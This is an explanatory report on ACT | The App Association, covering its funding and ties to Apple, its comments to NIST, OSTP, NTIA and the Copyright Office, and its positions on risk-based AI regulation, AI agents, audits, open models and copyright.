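# ACT | The App Association's comments on US federal AI policy

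## Who is ACT, and what does it ask of every agency?

ACT | The App Association is a Washington trade association that lobbies governments on technology policy. It says it represents small software companies, though large technology companies provide most of its money. Since 2019 ACT has written to most of the federal bodies that shape US policy on artificial intelligence (AI). They include the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes voluntary technical guidance, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. These bodies have asked about matters as different as technical standards and research funding, but ACT's core request hardly varies. It asks them to apply existing law before writing new rules, match any new rules to the risk, and give responsibility to the company best able to reduce that risk.

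The initials stand for Association for Competitive Technology. According to ACT's *Building for Tomorrow Today* (2026), the group began in 1998, when small technology firms objected to some of the remedies proposed in the US and European antitrust cases against Microsoft. The firms had built their businesses on Microsoft's software and did not want regulators to break it up. ACT started calling itself "the App Association" in 2008, as smartphones spread, and in May 2026 it announced a return to its original name. Its first campaign defended a dominant platform against antitrust enforcers, and critics accuse it of since doing the same for Apple.

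### Members and money

A technology firm can join if it falls under either the US government's size limit for small businesses in its industry or an international limit of 250 employees. On its website, ACT gives the example of a custom programming firm, which could take in $35 million a year and still qualify if it had fewer than 250 employees. Membership is free. Companies above the limits can only be sponsors, and their money covers the cost of membership.

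ACT has claimed more than 5,000 members. Outsiders cannot confirm the number because ACT publishes only a sample of them, saying that opponents of its policies might single out small firms for attack. The European Union's lobbying register offers a partial check. LobbyFacts, a website that republishes the register, shows no member organisations in ACT's entry for 2023. By 2025 the entry listed 488 companies, according to *Apple/Google/Amazon lobbying front takes astroturfing to new level of deception* (2025), an article on ip fray, a patent-news site that is openly hostile to ACT. The list was not limited to European firms, since it included American ones such as Hinge Health. ip fray also asked ChatGPT how many of the 488 had published apps in the Apple or Google stores, and it answered 95. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot can easily miss a small publisher and a firm that writes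 software for clients is still a software firm.

In 2024, ACT's president, Morgan Reed, gave the Senate Commerce Committee the names of several ACT members in *Protecting Americans’ Privacy and the AI Accelerant*. The appendix paired senators on the committee with small technology firms from their own states, including a Massachusetts company that makes a mat for detecting diabetic foot ulcers.

ACT usually introduces itself by the size of the "app economy" it says it represents. ACT (2023) told OSTP that this economy is worth about $1.8 trillion and responsible for 6.1 million American jobs, and ACT (2025) repeated both figures twenty months later. ACT (2019) had given NIST lower figures, $1.3 trillion and 5.7 million jobs. The current figures come from ACT's *State of the App Economy* (2022), which counts device manufacturers, operating-system developers and the app stores themselves. The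 $1.8 trillion therefore includes some of Apple's and Google's business as well as that of the small firms selling through their stores. The report's short note on method names sources such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau but includes no calculation.

Mandel and Shapiro (2022) put the number lower, at 2.56 million American jobs in January 2022, in *U.S. App Economy Update, 2022*, a study for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank. They searched job postings for mobile-app skills, then added support staff and the local jobs that app companies and their workers sustain, including some bank tellers and restaurant workers. Even with those jobs, their estimate is less than half of ACT's. The two estimates define app jobs differently, so neither refutes the other. ACT's figure also doesn't show how many people ACT represents, because it covers the whole industry.

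ACT's revenue was $4.4 million in 2018, $9.4 million in 2020 and $15.5 million in 2024, according to its tax returns as summarised in ProPublica's *Association For Competitive Technology*. Contributions made up 96 percent of the 2024 total. The summaries do not list the donors, but since members pay nothing, nearly all of this money presumably came from sponsors.

In September 2022, Bloomberg reported that more than half of ACT's sponsorship revenue in 2020 came from Apple. ACT confirmed the share to Gizmodo's reporter for *Apple’s Quietly Funding an ‘Astroturf Lobbying Group’ Claiming to Represent App Developers* ("astroturf" means fake grassroots) but didn't give a dollar amount. Half of that year's contributions would be about $4.7 million. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said Apple's true share was much higher than half. ACT declined to discuss later years until its tax returns were released,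 so Apple's current share is unknown. ACT now lists Amazon, Apple, Continental, Intel, Verisign and Verizon as sponsors.

Critics conclude that ACT is a front. Krista Brown of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, told Gizmodo that ACT had taken positions that hurt developers and suited Apple. Gizmodo cited Apple v. Pepper, the 2019 decision in which the Supreme Court let iPhone owners sue Apple over app prices, as one example. Reed said ACT was "extremely disappointed" by the ruling. In July 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory (2023) and a German group, LobbyControl, filed a complaint that ACT's entry in the EU register was misleading about whose interests it represents, and asked for ACT to be removed. ACT's entry for that year declared no major contributions. This may not have broken the rules, since LobbyControl was itself calling for a new requirement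 that trade associations disclose their funding.

ACT says its members set its agenda. Its communications director, Karen Groppe, told Gizmodo that they had done so since 1998, and attributed the growth in sponsorship in 2020 to ACT's work on privacy, broadband and help for members early in the pandemic. ACT executives told Bloomberg that they take no direction from Apple on policy, though they consider its views. ACT also insists that Apple is a sponsor, not a member, but Apple's *Public Policy Advocacy* lists ACT among the trade associations to which the company "belonged" in 2025. Apple adds that it reviews its memberships every year to make sure the groups "represent Apple's core interests".

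ACT and its critics agree that sponsors fund the group and that Apple was the largest in 2020, but they disagree about how much the money determines ACT's positions. The critics' evidence is strongest on app stores, where Apple charges developers commissions of 15 to 30 percent and the two plainly have different interests. The evidence is less directly relevant to AI, where a small developer and a large sponsor might want the same rule for different reasons, so each request has to be examined separately.

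### What a filing can do

ACT makes most of its requests in filings, which are letters to federal bodies that have asked for outside views. An agency publishes a notice with questions and a deadline in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Anyone may answer, and the answers usually become public. If the agency has proposed a binding rule, it must consider the comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court can strike the rule down if it fails to. A request for comment or information comes earlier and creates no such duty. The agency can borrow a commenter's wording or ignore the letter, and it does not count letters as votes. At that stage, a filing can still give officials facts and ready-made wording while they are drafting. This influence is hard to trace, and in its March 2025 filing ACT expressly allowed the government to reuse its text without attribution.

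ACT's main AI filings include these:

- 10 June 2019: ACT answered NIST's questions about technical standards for AI.
- 7 July 2023: ACT advised OSTP on a national AI strategy and attached its policy principles in full.
- 31 May 2024: ACT (2024) commented on NIST's draft guidance for developing generative AI securely.
- 11 October 2024: ACT (2024) responded to a reporting rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security, a Commerce Department agency. The rule concerned "dual-use foundation models", large general models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.
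- 14 March 2025: ACT told OSTP what it wanted in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.
- 29 May 2025: ACT (2025) commented on the federal plan for AI research and development.
- Late 2025: ACT answered OSTP's question about which regulations hold AI back.

In 2023 and 2024 ACT also wrote to the US Copyright Office and to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another advisory agency in the Commerce Department. Its comments to NTIA were about accountability and open models. Of the listed filings, only the one from October 2024 concerned a proposed binding rule. ACT's request has stayed much the same. In May 2026 it again called for "risk-based and scalable" regulation, citing a letter signed by more than 100 companies from 36 countries.

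### The policy principles in 2023

ACT released its policy principles in 2021 and has revised them since. The July 2023 version has ten headings. In 2018, ACT's health project, the Connected Health Initiative, had convened a task force on AI in healthcare, which published an earlier set of principles in February 2019.

The 2023 text begins with existing law. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that uses AI to deceive its customers already breaks it. ACT concludes that Congress should find out how such laws apply to AI before it creates new powers or a new agency. ACT wants regulators to enforce existing prohibitions in AI cases, but it is much less keen on their adding new ones. In the letter that accompanied the principles, it objected to agencies using their existing authority to draft broad new rules, and cited the Federal Trade Commission's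 work on data and surveillance as an example of rulemaking from "speculative and undemonstrated harms".

Where oversight is necessary, ACT wants it to increase with the risk. Reed told senators that software that checks whether a pizza's toppings are in the right place does not need as much scrutiny as a tool for advising doctors. ACT also wants liability to depend on the ability to reduce risk. It asks for "appropriate incentives" for those who can do most to reduce a risk within the value chain, which is the sequence of companies and people an AI product passes through, from the model's developer to the final user. ACT says developers should work rigorously, document their methods and describe risks truthfully in plain language. The standards to meet are safety, efficacy and, until ACT dropped it in 2025, equity.

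On privacy, ACT accepts "reasonable" limits on data collection, along with consent and consumer rights, but opposes "undue barriers" to processing data. Reed was more specific in his testimony, asking for a single federal privacy law that would override state laws. He argued against any law that bans all processing of personal data except for listed purposes, because AI often turns up uses for data that nobody foresaw when it was collected. He also opposed exempting small firms, arguing that an exempt firm might lose the protection of the federal law and face a different set of rules in every state.

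ACT calls bias one of the "more pressing issues" with machine learning and asks regulators to examine where data comes from and whether flaws in it harm users, including through unlawful discrimination. It is more cautious about transparency mandates and wants research into their costs and benefits first, so that policymakers know when forced disclosure would reduce a risk. It also says compliance rules should not undercut intellectual property or trade secrets. Under ethics, ACT lists consistency with international human rights conventions, data from across social groups, and legal protection for sensitive information an AI tool may reveal about its user. The remaining headings, on design, affordability and education, are unlikely to be controversial.

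Much of this is hard to oppose, but the 2019 text was more demanding in two respects. ACT told NIST then that it should be possible to audit, validate and explain an AI system's algorithms, data and decisions, more thoroughly where the risk was greater, and that developers should promptly report adverse events to oversight bodies. The 2023 principles include neither item. The two lists are not fully comparable, because the 2019 list was a guide for voluntary standards and the later one is advice to lawmakers. Still, the reporting obligation that ACT left out of the version it sends to regulators is among the more concrete things they could take from such a list.

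### Who does what: the roles framework

ACT's *AI Roles & Interdependency Framework* (2024) specifies who counts as "those best able to reduce a risk." It is a table that defines each kind of actor, lists its duties, and matches it to tasks in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023. ACT attached the table to its filings of October 2024 and March 2025. The March version lists "efficacy" instead of "bias" among the problems a model developer should look for.

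Suppose a firm of ten people sells clinics an app that reads patients' messages and ranks them for a nurse to answer. The app's language model is a large company's foundation model, a general model that others can adapt to many tasks, which the firm rents through another company's cloud platform. ACT has members in a similar business, such as Rimidi in Atlanta, which sells software that helps clinicians monitor patients with diabetes and other chronic conditions.

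Under the 2025 text, the model developer must first assess what safety and efficacy problems the model might have and record what it did about them in a system card or similar document. It must also explain how to adapt the model for foreseeable uses and what limits its tests found. If the model tends to misread abbreviations for drug doses, the app firm should learn that from this information. The platform developer must then test for problems that arise from using or modifying the model on its platform, fix what it can and document the results.

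The ten-person firm has three duties of its own. It must specify what the app is for, so that weaknesses in the underlying model do not get worse in use. It must design the screen so that a nurse can act on the ranking safely, for instance by showing the reason for each ranking or letting the nurse report mistakes. And it must give the clinic and its staff clear documentation.

The clinic is then responsible for following the firm's instructions, setting a policy on how staff may use the app, and arranging the work so that a bad ranking is unlikely to lead to a bad decision. Staff must be able to override the app. The clinic also needs a way to report new problems to the developer and an explanation of the tool that its patients can understand. The nurse takes the training, reviews the ranking before acting on it, reports errors, and respects patients' choices about their data. ACT expects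 the review and reporting only when the nurse knows that the app uses AI. Patients have no row of their own, although ACT's definition of an end user, anyone who "directly interacts with or benefits from" the product, is broad enough to include them.

Under this division, the small firm need not look for hidden flaws in a model that it did not build and cannot open up, test the platform, or supervise the clinic's staff. This makes sense because the model developer can run one set of tests for thousands of customers, who would otherwise each have to attempt it with less information. ACT still expects the firm, like all developers, to protect privacy from the earliest stage of design, to scale its risk management to the likely harm and, "when feasible", to use algorithms that someone can audit. In the column for NIST's tasks, ACT even gives the app firm the same seven entries as the developer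 of the foundation model. One of them is impact assessment, which, in NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*, covers accountability, harmful bias, product safety and liability.

ACT's table also leaves unclear who, in this example, should check that the app puts urgent messages first when used with real patients in real clinics. This may be the test that matters most to the patient. ACT assigns this kind of testing to the developer of an AI platform for a particular field such as health, but the example has no separate company of that kind. The firm's general duty to manage risk may cover the test, or the firm may itself count as a health platform developer, since ACT's definition includes anyone who "creates or uses" such a platform.

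The other difficulty is enforcement, because ACT describes "roles" but no penalty for neglecting them. It doesn't say whether the "appropriate responsibilities and incentives" it recommends for those who can reduce risk should come from regulators, courts or contracts. Everything the small firm does depends on what the model developer tells it, but a customer with ten employees has little power to demand a better system card if the one it gets lacks detail.

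## How does ACT want AI risks to be managed and checked?

ACT wants companies to manage AI risks by following voluntary guidance, preferably NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A company that uses the framework sets policies and responsibilities for AI, works out where a system could do harm, measures those risks and deals with them. ACT wrote to NIST at least three times before the agency published version 1.0 in January 2023.

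### Keeping NIST's framework voluntary

ACT sent one letter in August 2021, before NIST had released a draft. Most of its requests were general, asking that NIST promote good design and ethics and that developers truthfully describe their products' intended uses and risks. The longest part of the letter was about patents on technology that any product built to a technical standard must use. ACT wanted NIST to support policies that make the owners license these patents to everyone on fair terms and that limit their power to have courts block a product. It argued that small firms cannot afford years of litigation over royalties. Apple has the same interest because its phones use many such standards. ACT repeated most of this argument in both of its 2022 letters.

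ACT examined NIST's wording much more closely in April 2022, when it commented on the first draft of the AI risk framework. It liked the draft's focus on what a system is for and its flexibility for different industries. It pointed out that a company selling a digital thermometer may only need to show that people can use it and find it useful, while a pacemaker manufacturer may have to provide a clinical study. ACT asked NIST to update the framework regularly, ideally every year, because international standards for AI risk were still immature. It also wanted the US to offer the framework to other countries as an alternative to "top-down and one-size-fits-all mandates".

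ACT's most specific request was for NIST's framework to state that adoption was voluntary and that the text was not a baseline for judging behaviour in litigation. ACT worried that people suing a company would treat the framework as a mandatory standard, so that failing to follow it would look like negligence. By September 2022 ACT thought such use in court was inevitable, and it asked for a prominent statement that NIST did not intend to create a legal standard of care.

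In response to the draft, ACT's September letter also asked that the framework not make buyers responsible for checking their suppliers, since a healthcare provider often has no practical way to audit an AI product it has bought or the data behind it. The letter asked NIST not to discourage deliberate "bias" in health tools, because an algorithm that looks for patients who are unusually susceptible to a disease has to treat groups differently.

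NIST kept the framework voluntary, but it had planned to do so before ACT's first letter. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) quotes a joint US-EU roadmap from December 2022 that described the framework as "not a compliance mechanism". This is close to what ACT wanted, although the statement is not about lawsuits and does not come from the framework itself. Version 1.0 of the framework lists fairness "with harmful bias managed" among the qualities of trustworthy AI, which leaves room for the health tools ACT described. However, ACT's letter had already praised the draft for addressing harmful bias, so ACT's request probably does not explain the wording.

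A disclaimer might not have helped much anyway. In *Securing AI Agent Systems* (2026), Wallsten and Oh Lam of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, argue that voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in practice. They expect courts to use NIST's standards as a benchmark for reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to copy them into their own requirements. If they are right, ACT had good reason to worry, whatever NIST says it intends.

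ACT also asked more of developers in 2022 than it does now. The policy principles attached to its April 2022 letter kept the items on auditing and adverse events from its 2019 list. They also called on policymakers to require developers to describe risks truthfully, and to require "identification, disclosure, and mitigation of bias". By July 2023, ACT had dropped the items on auditing and adverse events. It wrote of "encouraging" truthful descriptions, only for products intended for consumers, and asked agencies to examine bias but not to require its disclosure. ACT weakened its advice to the same audience within about 15 months, since the 2022 list, unlike the 2019 one, was already addressed to policymakers. ACT said that it updates the principles to reflect new laws and new knowledge about AI, but this does not explain these particular changes.

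### Generative AI and AI agents

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told NIST to produce guidance on generative AI. In February 2024 ACT welcomed the order as "a critical and timely prompt" for coordinated policy. It supported a generative AI companion to NIST's risk framework, and wanted it to include practical tips and some discussion of the technology's benefits so that small firms would not read it as a warning against using the technology.

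Much of the February letter was about testing. ACT supported red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and asked NIST to distinguish attacks on a model from attacks on the whole product, including its data and user interface. It also warned that testers who check whether a model will produce sexual images of children might commit a crime if it does. ACT suggested a trusted channel for sharing test methods and results, like the centres through which companies already exchange warnings about cyberattacks.

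ACT wanted audits and other evaluations to become more demanding as the risk increased. It said government alone should not dictate the criteria. It also asked NIST to survey existing work before writing any, since some industries were only beginning to build testing networks and had no agreed criteria. This fairly describes an immature field, though it leaves open when the field would be mature enough for requirements.

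In its letter of 31 May 2024 on NIST's draft companion, the Generative AI Profile, ACT restated its ten policy principles and asked NIST to follow the roles framework, but did not discuss any passage of the draft. On the same day, ACT sent nearly the same letter about NIST's draft guidance on secure software development. It even asked NIST in that letter to change the "generative AI profile", the subject of the other letter. Officials revising either draft would have found little they could use in these letters.

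AI agents can take actions, such as sending an email or changing a file, as well as produce text. In January 2026 NIST (2026) asked how to secure them and said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines. ACT (2026) replied in a letter that security measures should be stricter for agents with more authority, because the same model can be safe in one job and dangerous in another. For example, an agent that can only read a calendar needs fewer controls than one that can pay invoices, even if both use the same model.

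ACT proposed a short assessment to apply this idea. A company would record what the agent can do outside its own system, how tightly its environment confines it, and what tools and sensitive data it can reach. The company would also record how people oversee the agent's more consequential actions and what documentation covers safe use and incident response. Most developers would follow a basic set of practices, and those with higher-risk agents would do more. This is one of ACT's best proposals because a small firm can answer most of the questions about its own product without knowing how the underlying model works.

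ACT also warned NIST against guidance that assumes every company has a compliance department. It cited a Reuters report that some small defence suppliers were considering leaving the industry because of the cost of new cybersecurity certification. Wallsten and Oh Lam reviewed the more than 80 substantive responses to NIST and found that only ACT directly raised the danger of locking out small developers. They take the concern seriously but don't think it is currently a major problem, because many kinds of company supply parts of agent systems and none dominates. They worry more that NIST will choose one company's design, for instance for verifying an agent's identity, and force competitors to build around it. Almost every respondent shared ACT's wish for NIST to extend its existing frameworks.

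ACT dropped equity from its 2025 text, but the policy principles attached to its 2026 letter include it again, alongside safety and efficacy. They also recommend "diversity, equity, and inclusion best practices" for reducing harmful bias. ACT may have restored this language deliberately, or it may have attached an older version of the principles.

### Who should audit AI systems?

In April 2023, NTIA asked the public 34 questions about AI accountability, including whether the government should require audits or licences. It received more than 1,440 comments. About 175 came from organisations or people writing on behalf of institutions, and roughly 48 percent of these were from industry. ACT's comment was number 1,397 in the docket, and in February 2024 ACT referred NIST to that comment for its views on evaluating AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) and SIIA, a software industry association,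 also asked NTIA for a risk-based approach.

In its July 2023 letter to OSTP, which may differ in some details from its NTIA comment, ACT noted that public and private efforts might lead to "trusted audits, assessments, and certifications". It didn't object to these, but it didn't ask the government to require them either. Its main complaint was that agencies were proposing "starkly different approaches to AI accountability", some with little public benefit. It wanted OSTP to bring all the agencies, including the independent regulators, into line with NIST's voluntary framework.

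In its March 2024 report, NTIA agreed with ACT on several points. It wanted accountability measures to match the level of risk, cover the whole value chain and vary by sector. NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, told reporters that high risk would look different in different sectors, according to Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024).

NTIA went beyond ACT in recommending compulsory checks. Davidson said the government "ought to require independent audits of the highest risk AI systems", such as those that directly affect people's physical safety or health, as quoted in Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). He compared these audits to those that certify public companies' accounts. Audits would take place before release and in some cases continue afterwards, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *NTIA issues report on recommended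 federal government actions to promote accountable AI*. NTIA also wanted the government to have more capacity to oversee AI across sectors, and acknowledged that some agencies might lack the legal authority to impose such requirements. Giving them that authority would probably mean creating new powers, which ACT asks Congress not to do before it understands how existing law applies.

ACT's roles framework relies heavily on model developers to document their models' flaws. NTIA considered such disclosure necessary but insufficient, because its effect depends on whether regulators, courts or customers can act on it. NTIA also focused on developers and deployers as the most relevant targets for policy, while ACT gives duties to the people who use the product as well.

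ACT's table leaves unclear who checks that the ten-person firm's app, which ranks patients' messages, puts urgent ones first. An independent audit could settle that. But the firm might have to pay for the audit, and a fixed cost that a large company would barely notice could be serious for such a small one. ACT has a reasonable argument here for cheap, standardised audits, but a weaker one for leaving them voluntary, since the patient bears the risk whatever the size of the firm.

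### Open models and reporting to the government

On 27 March 2024, the day NTIA published its accountability report, ACT responded to another NTIA inquiry, about AI models whose weights are widely available. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or modify the model without the developer's permission. ACT said open models could help competition and transparency because outside developers can find problems and suggest improvements. It acknowledged that a licence cannot stop someone from misusing a model, but still wanted the market, not the government, to develop licensing terms.

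Several of ACT's requests were about definitions. ACT said openness is a matter of degree, since a developer may release a model's weights but not its training data or code. It also asked NTIA not to treat "open" as a synonym for "dual-use". Otherwise, rules for the most dangerous models might later apply to harmless open ones.

ACT also objected to using computing power as a measure of danger. Regulators can count the floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps, used to train a model and apply a rule above a certain total. ACT said that a high count does not necessarily mean a higher risk and that thresholds should depend mainly on what a model can do. This is right in principle, as a smaller model built for a dangerous purpose could be more dangerous than a larger one built for translation. But a developer can tell in advance whether a model will cross a computing threshold, whereas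 someone has to test the model to find out its capabilities. A computing threshold also suits ACT's members, since small firms seldom train models that come near it. A capability threshold could apply to a small firm that had adapted someone else's powerful model.

ACT did not repeat this objection in October 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters report to it. ACT accepted that the bureau had national defence reasons to collect this information. But it was concerned about the cost to other companies, since large developers often pass the burden of compliance on to those that build on their models.

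ACT also found the proposal ambiguous. The bureau expected the rule to affect only a few companies, but its definition of "covered U.S. persons" included any organisation formed under US law. ACT asked whether all of them would have to report every quarter that they had done nothing relevant. If so, the total cost would be enormous, and the volume of paperwork would make any useful information hard to find. The bureau could have fixed this with a clearer definition and still received reports from the companies it cared about.

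### Demonstrated or potential harm?

ACT is inconsistent about what kind of harm should justify oversight. In its open-weights letter, ACT told NTIA to address harms that are "demonstrable and systemic" and to ignore hypothetical ones, but in the next paragraph it asked for oversight "proportionate to potential harms". ACT also referred to potential harms in the body of its October 2024 letter to the Bureau of Industry and Security. In the attached roles framework, however, it said that requirements on small businesses should follow from "demonstrated harms" and that oversight should be proportionate to them. In its February 2024 letter to NIST, ACT used the phrase "known potential harms".

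A regulator could partly reconcile these positions by requiring evidence that a type of harm is real before making a rule, then deciding how strict to be based on the damage a particular product might do. For instance, evidence that dosing errors injure patients would justify checks on a new prescription app that had not yet hurt anyone. This reading fits the letter to NTIA but not the roles framework, which bases even the level of oversight on harm already demonstrated.

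ACT doesn't say what counts as a demonstration. Its standard allows early action if a laboratory test showing that a model can help a novice make a weapon is enough, but not if somebody has to be hurt first.

ACT makes the case for waiting. In the principles attached to its 2026 letter, ACT argued that a heavy set of rules based on present knowledge would probably be "fundamentally out of date" in five to ten years. Companies would pay for compliance even if the harm never appeared, and small ones would find this hardest. Existing laws against deception and other misconduct would still apply in the meantime. Waiting can also reveal which company in the value chain was best placed to prevent a failure, and ACT wants responsibility assigned on that basis.

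The privacy group EPIC (2021) took the opposite view in comments to NIST published on the same day as ACT's first letter about the risk framework. It said the framework must prevent potential harms as well as those already happening. This argument is strongest when the first harm could be severe or irreversible. The executive order's definition of dual-use models includes those that could make it much easier for non-experts to produce biological or nuclear weapons. The first demonstrated harm from such a model could be an attack, and a law that punishes the people responsible would come too late for the victims.

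ACT's own examples support acting early in dangerous cases. In its April 2022 letter, ACT approved of the idea that a pacemaker maker may need a clinical study, because greater risk calls for deeper analysis. It did not suggest that regulators wait for a pacemaker to fail. Its proposal for AI agents also allows early action, because a company can see what an agent has permission to do before anything goes wrong. Waiting for evidence is sensible when mistakes are small and easy to correct, as with software that checks pizza toppings. For dual-use models, literally requiring demonstrated harm before acting would be less cautious than the rules ACT already accepts for medical devices.

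## What does ACT want from copyright law?

Small software companies have interests on both sides of the dispute over AI and copyright. They own code, which the law protects as a literary work, and lose money when someone copies it. They also write code and build products with AI models that other companies trained on vast amounts of other people's work. In *Copyright*, a brief for the Congress elected in 2024, ACT called app makers "both licensee and licensor" and asked for both flexible use of copyrighted work and strong protection against piracy. By the highest estimates, piracy costs app makers $46 billion a year.

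The ten-person firm whose app ranks patients' messages would want to stop a competitor from copying its software. But if a court ruled that a developer had unlawfully trained the language model the firm uses, the firm might have to pay more for the model or find another one. ACT told Congress that larger technology companies' interests "do not always align" with those of small businesses on these questions.

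### Training, licences and liability

The U.S. Copyright Office, which registers works and advises Congress, began a study of AI in August 2023 by publishing the notice *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023). The study drew more than 10,000 comments. No written comments by ACT from late 2023 have surfaced. ACT's known contribution is its *Notice of Ex Parte Communication* (2024), which summarizes a 30-minute meeting on 29 July 2024. Four ACT employees and people from twelve member companies took part.

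The members said they had not written internal policies on AI because they did not know what the law allowed. ACT asked the Office to distinguish "influence" from "copying", and suggested that infringement might be less likely when a work draws on thousands of sources than when it draws on a few. This is plausible for a logo or an advertisement, but less so for software, because a model trained on thousands of programs can still reproduce part of one exactly.

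Open-source licences let anyone use a piece of code on certain conditions, and some require any program that includes the code to be open source too. ACT said that AI training often removes the licence, and that the model may then output the code to a developer who doesn't know where it came from. The developer might infringe copyright by accident and have to make a proprietary product open source. ACT feared that the developer's clients could be liable too.

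In the notice, ACT took no position on whether training is generally lawful, whether AI companies should pay for it, or whether they should disclose their data. It had addressed these questions six months earlier for the Canadian government, in its *Consultation on Copyright in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ACT wanted courts to decide case by case whether training was "fair dealing", Canada's counterpart to American fair use. It thought courts in several countries were already leaning towards allowing the use of large datasets for learning. On licensing, it said no standard practice existed and copyright owners could use technical signals to tell web crawlers to stay away. It did not answer a question about how much owners should be paid.

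ACT urged Canada to publish guidance on liability and to change the law only if "systemic problems" appeared. It also acknowledged that the effect on its members could be catastrophic if generative AI turned out in some cases to be copying and pasting, because companies had already done so much work with it.

Engine (2023), a non-profit that lobbies for startups, asked the Copyright Office for much more. It argued that training does not infringe copyright and that, if it does, it is fair use. Engine said the average startup with early outside funding has about $55,000 a month for all its expenses. Such a company could not trace and negotiate with the owner of every work in a large dataset, or risk damages of up to $150,000 per work. Engine also opposed licences negotiated collectively or imposed by law, because training data is too varied and each item contributes too little.

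Engine's rule would give small firms certainty from the start. ACT's case-by-case approach leaves them with much of the uncertainty they complained about, because someone has to pay for a lawsuit to get an answer. But Engine's rule would also let a large company train on a small firm's published code without permission or payment. ACT's more cautious position makes sense for a group whose members both own code and use models.

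The two groups also differ on liability: Engine wants to protect developers of general-purpose tools when users direct those tools to produce infringing material, while ACT is concerned about users who infringe unintentionally. ACT doesn't say who should compensate the copyright owner if such a user is not liable. Its roles framework implies that the model developer often should, because the developer is best placed to track licences and filter output. ACT came closer to this position in its Canadian submission, which said that a provider with reason to know of an infringement should take reasonable steps to remedy it.

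The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) falls between Engine's position and that of many copyright owners. US courts decide fair use by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used and the effect on its market. The Office concluded that only some training would qualify. Noncommercial research that does not reproduce the works is likely to be fair use. Copying from pirate sites to generate competing material is unlikely to be fair use, at least where licences are reasonably available.

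Engine and others had argued that compulsory payment would entrench the largest AI companies. The Office took this concern seriously but said that it does not alter the fair use analysis and is better left to antitrust law. It thought that fees based on a share of revenue, with no large upfront payment, might suit smaller developers. For now, it recommended leaving licensing to the market. This is close to ACT's preference for waiting, though the Office was much more optimistic about licensing than ACT had been in Canada. Copyright Alliance (2025), which represents copyright owners, went further and argued that undermining licensing would be "the real hindrance to AI innovation".

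The status of Part 3 is uncertain. The Office released it as a "pre-publication" version less than 24 hours before its head, Shira Perlmutter, was dismissed, according to Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*. HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025) noted that there was no final version as of July 2025. That month ACT held a briefing on Capitol Hill, where the head of the Copyright Alliance, an executive from a technology trade association and a former general counsel of the Office, none of them from a small software company, agreed that Congress did not need to legislate yet.

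By late 2026, US courts had still not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta on fair use, but they disagreed sharply about whether a flood of AI-generated work could count as harm to the market for human work. In September 2026 an appeals court rejected the fair use defence of ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so its ruling left the larger question open (Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). Anthropic separately settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. A small firm that rents a model therefore cannot be sure that the developer trained it lawfully.

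### Who owns work made with AI?

ACT has changed what it emphasises about ownership. In January 2020 it told the US Patent and Trademark Office that an algorithm's developer might also be the author of its output if the algorithm did most of the work and the user did very little. It did not think that just running someone else's algorithm should necessarily make a person an author. This position would have favoured companies that make AI systems over those that use them.

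By 2024 many of ACT's members were running other companies' models, and ACT was defending the user's claim to copyright. It told Canada that the US registration system was "unworkable". Applicants had to disclaim any AI-generated material that was more than trivial, and the Copyright Office did not seem to accept that prompting a model was human input. ACT wanted the Office to consider how much a person had contributed, however much AI was involved. It made the same request at the July 2024 meeting and in its March 2025 letter to OSTP.

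The U.S. Copyright Office had already given its answer in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), published that January. It agreed that copyright depends on human authorship and that a work does not lose protection because its creator used AI as an assistant. Copyright can also cover the creative way a person selects, arranges or modifies AI output. But the Office found that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give a person enough control to count as the author of the output, and it saw no case for changing the law.

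A programmer who edits and arranges an AI tool's suggestions can own those creative contributions, but a component generated entirely from a prompt may belong to nobody. ACT is right that a long exchange with a model can involve real skill. But the Copyright Office still has to pay some attention to how much the AI produced, because it must separate that material from the human contribution to know what it is protecting.

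The first part of the U.S. Copyright Office's study concerned digital replicas, which imitate a real person's voice or appearance. The Office recommended a federal law against distributing deceptive replicas without permission (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). In its brief to Congress, ACT accepted that such a law could work if it addressed free speech, the liability of AI providers and other reasonable exceptions.

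### Can testing replace disclosure of training data?

ACT has consistently resisted requirements to disclose training data, but not always equally firmly. In January 2024 it asked Canada to "hold off" on strict rules because disclosure could be burdensome for systems trained on a great deal of material. In March 2025 it advised OSTP against any disclosure of proprietary information such as training data. By October 2025 it opposed only mandates that go "beyond what is necessary for safety or accountability". This is a substantial concession, although ACT did not say who would decide what was necessary or whether "accountability" included accountability to copyright owners.

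In its March letter, ACT argued that knowing what a model trained on does not prove that it works for a particular purpose. It proposed instead testing the model where people will use it, with data that represents those people. This is good advice for the clinic, which would learn more about whether the app puts urgent messages first by trying it on its own patients' messages than by reading a list of the websites in the training data.

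Such a test is almost useless to a copyright owner, who wants to know whether the developer copied a particular work and how it obtained the copy. If a model reproduces a long passage, that is evidence of copying, but the developer may have used the work even if the model doesn't reproduce it. One of the licensing organisations quoted in Part 3 told the Copyright Office that "only those making copies know what they are copying".

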